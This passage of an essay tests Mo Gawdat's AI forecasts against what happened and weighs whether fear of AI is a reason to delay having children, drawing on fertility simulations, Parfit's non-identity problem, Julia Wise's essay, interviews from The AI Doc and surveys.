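Gawdat gave dates for some of the forecasts he made to Bartlett in 2023, so those can be tested. The dates for other forecasts, made before and after that interview, have not yet arrived.

| Said in | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-5 "could be within a few months" | About the end of 2023 | Wrong: OpenAI released it in August 2025 |
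| June 2023 | "Furlough with AI within the next year" | June 2024 | Wrong: no government set up such a scheme |
| June 2023 | AI likelier than climate change to disrupt the entire planet "within the next two years" | June 2025 | No such disruption; the comparison of odds is untestable |
| June 2023 | AI will "very soon" find "things we've never found out" | None given | Right |
| June 2023 | Unprecedented change in "2025, 2026", not 2040 | End of 2026 | Partly right: large in mathematics and programming, much smaller in most jobs |
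| October 2021 | An AI will be the smartest being on the planet | 2029 | Open |
| August 2025 | A clear slide into dystopia | 2027 | Open |
| June 2026 | 30% of jobs will disappear | 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | An "explosion" of AI agents | September 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | The world will be unrecognisable | End of 2027 | Open |

His best forecast, that machines would soon make discoveries of their own, came true in about six months. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues (2023) had a language model write thousands of short programs, kept the ones that scored best and asked the model to improve on them. This method is closer to Gawdat's story about teacher and student programs than ChatGPT's training is. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can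 choose from a grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, they found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025) later used a similar method in *AlphaEvolve* to find a way of multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. These results show that anyone who told Gawdat in 2023 that machines would never be original was wrong.

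Gawdat's worst forecast was about furlough. During COVID, the British government paid most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them, and he expected a similar scheme by the middle of 2024 for workers displaced by AI. No government introduced one, and the "mass job losses" he described to Bartlett had not happened by September 2026 either, though he had allowed up to seven years for those, until 2030.

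Some people in business think the change has come early. A Fortune article by Stoller (2026), published in June 2026, was headlined *AI disruption arrived 6 years early*. Gawdat was more cautious at a technology conference in Barcelona in September. *Mo Gawdat*, by Βλαχάκης (2026) for a Greek technology site, reports that he conceded jobs were not disappearing in the way the headlines claimed. He said companies had mainly replaced call-centre staff, and that several of them had lost money and customers and brought people back. He also said businesses had few real uses for AI agents so far.

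He explained this as a delay of about a year. In his view, people who work in AI already see what the headlines promise, while everyone else is waiting for software that makes AI easy to use, just as most people did not use computers until Windows and the Mac replaced typed commands. He may be right, but he had told Bartlett three years earlier that the change would come in 2025 or 2026, and a forecast is hard to disprove if its date keeps moving.

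On the whole, Gawdat has predicted what machines would be able to do better than how fast firms and governments would respond. In RNZ's *Former Google executive warns about AI's threat to mankind* (2021), he said that within eight years AI would be the smartest being on the planet and people would be "the apes". That was an extreme claim a year before ChatGPT. With three years left, it looks much less extreme, although he did not say how to measure it.

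His forecasts for 2027 are mostly about society, where his record is poor, and they are hard to reconcile with each other. If call-centre staff were still the main people losing work in September 2026, employers would have to cut far more jobs by the end of 2027 than they had in the previous three years to reach the 30% loss he forecast in June.

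## Is AI a reason to wait before having children?

Gawdat's remarks to Bartlett suggest an argument for waiting to have children, though he gave the advice in a few sentences and never set it out as an argument. He thought the future had never been so uncertain, and that a couple of years would bring "a bit of certainty". He asked "Why not?", implying that waiting had few drawbacks. He also believed that parents who love their children would not expose them to a danger they could avoid.

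The best reason for waiting, which Gawdat did not spell out, is that having a child is irreversible, while people who wait can still change their minds, at least for some years. It makes sense to delay an irreversible decision when useful information is coming. Whether the advice is good therefore depends on how much a couple could expect to learn in two years and what they would lose by waiting. For most people over 30 it was poor advice, and Gawdat's own forecasts are the strongest evidence against it.

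### What two years of waiting brought

The two years ended in June 2025. A couple who had followed the advice would have learned that AI had not yet disrupted the planet, but not whether it would. Specialists disagreed about the long-term danger as widely as ever. LeCun, who had called fear of a takeover ridiculous in 2023, still thought in September 2026 that AI doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same article gave an estimate of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. It listed the estimate of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, the same range he had given in 2023. Hinton's figure was 10% to 20%, though he said anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

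Gawdat later became more certain of the danger, but this didn't help anyone who had waited. Two months after his two years ran out, he forecast 12 to 15 bad years, which he considered unavoidable. If an uncertain danger was a reason to wait in 2023, a danger he considered unavoidable was a stronger one. By the same reasoning, couples should have kept waiting until some time between 2037 and 2040. A woman who was 30 when she heard the 2023 interview would by then be between 44 and 47.

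Near the end of that interview with The Diary of a CEO, Gawdat was already warning that two years would not be enough if people did not engage with the problem. In that case, he said, they would be in "very unfamiliar territory" until the end of the 2040s.

It is unclear whether Gawdat still stands by the advice, as no later interview has come to light in which he repeats or withdraws it. But by his own account the conditions he cited have not improved, and advice to wait until things settle down has no end date if they never do. Palmer's headline left out the time limit, and in that respect it was closer to what Gawdat's reasoning implies than his actual words were.

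### The cost of delay

How much a two-year delay costs depends mainly on the woman's age and on how many children she wants. Habbema, Eijkemans, Leridon and colleagues (2015), in *Realizing a desired family size*, used a computer simulation of fertility to estimate the latest age at which a woman can start trying for her first child and still have a given chance of the family she wants. Without IVF, the ages were:

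| Chance of reaching the desired family | One child | Two children | Three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32 | 27 | 23 |
| 75% | 37 | 34 | 31 |
| 50% | 41 | 38 | 35 |

If the chance falls in a straight line between the ages in the table, a woman who wants two children and would not use IVF has about an 84% chance of having both if she starts at 30, and about 79% if she waits until she is 32. For a woman of 36, the same two-year delay lowers the chance from about 62% to 50%, nearly three times as large a loss. IVF makes up for some of the loss, raising the latest starting age for a 90% chance of two children from 27 to 31.

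These figures also give a rough idea of how likely useful news must be for waiting to make sense. Suppose a woman would regret missing out on the family she wants exactly as much as having children in a world that then went badly wrong. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of news that rightly changes her mind is greater than the chance that the delay will prevent her from having a second child. She would need to put the chance of such news above about 4% at age 30 and about 12% at 36.

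Some people could reasonably have waited on those terms. A 25-year-old who waits until 27 still has a 90% chance of having two children, so even a slim chance of useful news might justify the delay. To justify waiting, a 36-year-old would have needed to believe there was at least a one-in-eight chance of decisive news by mid-2025, and none came.

Gawdat's 2025 forecast implies a longer wait, until a woman who was 30 in 2023 is at least 44. Most women who waited that long would never have a biological child. In the simulation, a woman who starts trying at 41 has only a 50% chance of having one child.

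### Would waiting protect the child?

A couple who wait two years will have a different child. Waiting doesn't help the child they would have had in 2024, because that child never exists. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Gawdat's question about whether loving parents would "expose" their children to the dangers ahead makes it sound as if the children already existed and could be kept somewhere safe until the dangers had passed.

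Parfit thought that waiting could be right. He imagined a 14-year-old girl who has a baby immediately and gives it a bad start in life, when she could have waited and given a different child a better start. Gawdat could defend his advice in the same way, but only if a child born later can expect a better life than one born now.

On Gawdat's 2025 forecast, waiting two years wouldn't spare a child the bad years. A child born in June 2023 would be two when they began and between 14 and 17 when they ended. A child born two years later would live through them from birth until between 12 and 15. Both would then have most of their lives ahead of them in a world that Gawdat expects to be better than today's, which is a fairly good argument for having children.

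People who expect AI to kill everyone can't count on those later decades, so they have to decide whether a short life is worth starting. Julia Wise, a mother who takes the danger seriously, argues in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024) that a reasonably happy life cut short is better than no life. She thinks most children are having a pretty good time from about the age of one, so even five, ten or twenty years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humanity does not last much longer. She admits there is little good data on how happy children are.

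History partly supports her view. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If he is right, a baby born today has at least that chance of dying before its tenth birthday. That is a dreadful risk by the standards of a rich country, where well under 1% of children die so young. Yet Our World in Data estimates that about a quarter of children born around 1950 died before they were 15, and few people would now say that their parents were wrong to have them. Extinction would be far worse for humanity than the same number of separate deaths, but no worse for the individual child.

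The risk that a child will suffer is harder to address than the risk that they will die early. Wise assumes in her argument that the worst case is death, and she says she has not properly thought through a dystopia or torture. Many philosophers hold that the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to have a child, but that the prospect of a happy life creates no duty to have one. On this view, people do not wrong anyone by deciding against children, and even a small chance of a terrible life is a strong reason not to have a child.

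But children have faced some chance of a terrible life in every period of history, so that chance is an argument against ever having children. One commenter under Wise's essay accepted this and wrote that giving birth is unfair whether the world ends in a year, in ten years or never. AI would be a reason to wait only if it made a terrible life more likely for a child born now than for one born two years later, and Gawdat gave no reason to think it does.

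### The same argument about climate change

Climate change became part of the debate about having children before AI did. Hickman, Marks, Pihkala and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021), and 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children.

The journalist Ezra Klein replied to such fears in *Your Kids Are Not Doomed* (2022). He pointed out that no mainstream climate model predicts a world as bad for people as that of 1950, let alone the Middle Ages. A child can be worse off because of warming and still have a good life. This argument is more convincing for a child in Toronto than for one in a poor country that is already dangerously hot.

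Klein's argument about the climate is also less convincing when applied to AI. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon will cause, so they can rule out the most extreme fears. Nobody can do this for AI, as the estimates from LeCun and Yampolskiy show. Someone can therefore accept everything Klein says about the climate and still be afraid of AI.

Climate campaigners also argue that each new person adds to the problem. Wynes and Nicholas (2017), in *The climate mitigation gap*, estimated that having one fewer child cuts carbon dioxide emissions by 58.6 tonnes a year in rich countries. Critics object that this figure attributes to parents the emissions of their descendants and assumes that those emissions won't fall much. The argument does not carry over to AI, because nobody thinks that having a child makes AI more dangerous. Gawdat, who wants machines to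 learn from decent people, might even say that it makes AI safer.

### Answers in *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher put the question about children to some of the best-known people in AI in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary released in March 2026 that he directed with Charlie Tyrell. He started work on it in 2023, at about the time he and his wife learned that they were expecting their first child. *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?* (Ostrovsky, 2026) highlights an exchange in which Roher asks the technology campaigner Tristan Harris the question in its title, and Harris replies, "It's not good news."

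In *Movie Review*, AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the answers Roher received when he asked people whether they would have a child today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, would not have one in the present circumstances. Many of the others who feared extinction also said no for themselves, but did not try to dissuade anyone else. Nearly all the optimists called this the best time in history to have a child.

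Dario Amodei advised people to do whatever they would have done anyway. According to Lee's account for the Korean site DigitalToday, he explained that there was too much uncertainty to say more, and accepted that this was not a satisfying answer. Gawdat started from the same uncertainty but reached the opposite conclusion. Waiting makes sense only if the uncertainty will soon shrink, and so far the evidence suggests it won't.

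His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, was much more cheerful. "I think it's a great time to have a kid," she said, as quoted in Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*, and added that she would probably have another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called parenthood exciting and overwhelming. He was not worried about children growing up with AI, although he said they would never be smarter than it in "raw IQ". Hassabis also spoke warmly about having children.

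These company leaders have an obvious interest in reassuring people. A chief executive who advised against having children because of his own product would alarm customers and investors and give regulators an argument for intervening. By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, Axios reported. Roher told Ostrovsky that Altman was not going to be "derailed by saying something stupid to some schmuck". Altman has also promoted AI as a help to parents, and Freedman (2025) described Altman's use of ChatGPT in raising his own child.

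Altman and Daniela Amodei at least seem sincere, since both chose to have children. But their children will be rich, which protects them from the unemployment Gawdat expects, so their example is less useful to a couple who both work in a call centre.

Mowshowitz has no AI company to protect and believes that AI could well kill everyone, but he sides with the optimists on this question, for the same reason as Wise. Yudkowsky also considers the danger very serious, but disagrees with him about children. Better forecasts alone would therefore not settle the question, because people also disagree about what makes a life worth starting.

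Roher told Toronto Life, in *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, that he broke down in front of his parents at the thought of bringing a son into such a world. They reminded him that there had always been some threat of apocalypse. This is weak evidence about AI, because the next alarm could be real even if earlier ones were false. But Roher's grandfather thought it worth having children even after living through a real catastrophe. The Nazis deported him to Auschwitz when he was 14, and he was the only member of his family to survive. He later moved to Canada and raised a family there.

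### Fear of the future in surveys

Surveys show that many people connect their family plans with the state of the world, but these surveys offer little evidence about AI. For *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), the United Nations Population Fund and the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. Money was the most common reason people gave for having fewer children than they wanted, at 39%, and 21% mentioned unemployment or insecure work. Nearly one in five mentioned fears about the future, such as climate change, wars and pandemics.

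The Pew Research Center found something similar in *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children* (2024). It asked 770 Americans under 50 who had no children and did not expect to have any for their major reasons. Of these, 38% cited the state of the world and 26% cited the environment, but 57% said they simply didn't want children.

None of these figures isolates AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That result doesn't show whether the fear affects anyone's family plans. It may not affect them much, since most people who expect the worst carry on as before, and 85% of the chatbot users in the same survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

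The subject became more prominent in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and Hubinger backed him. KESQ's *Parents confront a new fear* (2026) asked in its headline whether AI could end humanity before today's children grow up. A few people have acted on this fear. In an online discussion called *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, one parent said they had not had a second child because they increasingly believed transformative AI would arrive before 2040. But unlike Gawdat, this parent, who was more worried than he was about the long term, advised anyone who did want children to have them sooner, because the hardest part of parenting comes first and the rewards grow with time.

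AI can't have started the fall in birth rates. Rodriguez and Wiblin, who host a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, noted in September 2025 that the worldwide decline had sped up since 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Wiblin doubts even the most popular explanation, money, because birth rates are also falling in countries that are getting richer. He puts more weight on people having more other things to do with their time, and on the shortage of couples. In the European Union, the share of people aged 25 to 35 who are in a relationship has fallen from 67% in 1990 to 53.5%. If he is right, the reasons people give in surveys, including fear of the future, are an unreliable guide to why they have fewer children.

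Unlike fear of extinction, worry about jobs could still be a sensible reason to wait. A translator who expects to find out within a year whether her employer will replace her can put off a pregnancy until she knows, as people facing possible layoffs did long before AI. The answer will affect whether she can pay the rent. Worry about the child's own career is a weaker reason, because putting off a birth from 2027 to 2029 only means that the child will turn 20 in 2049 instead of 2047.
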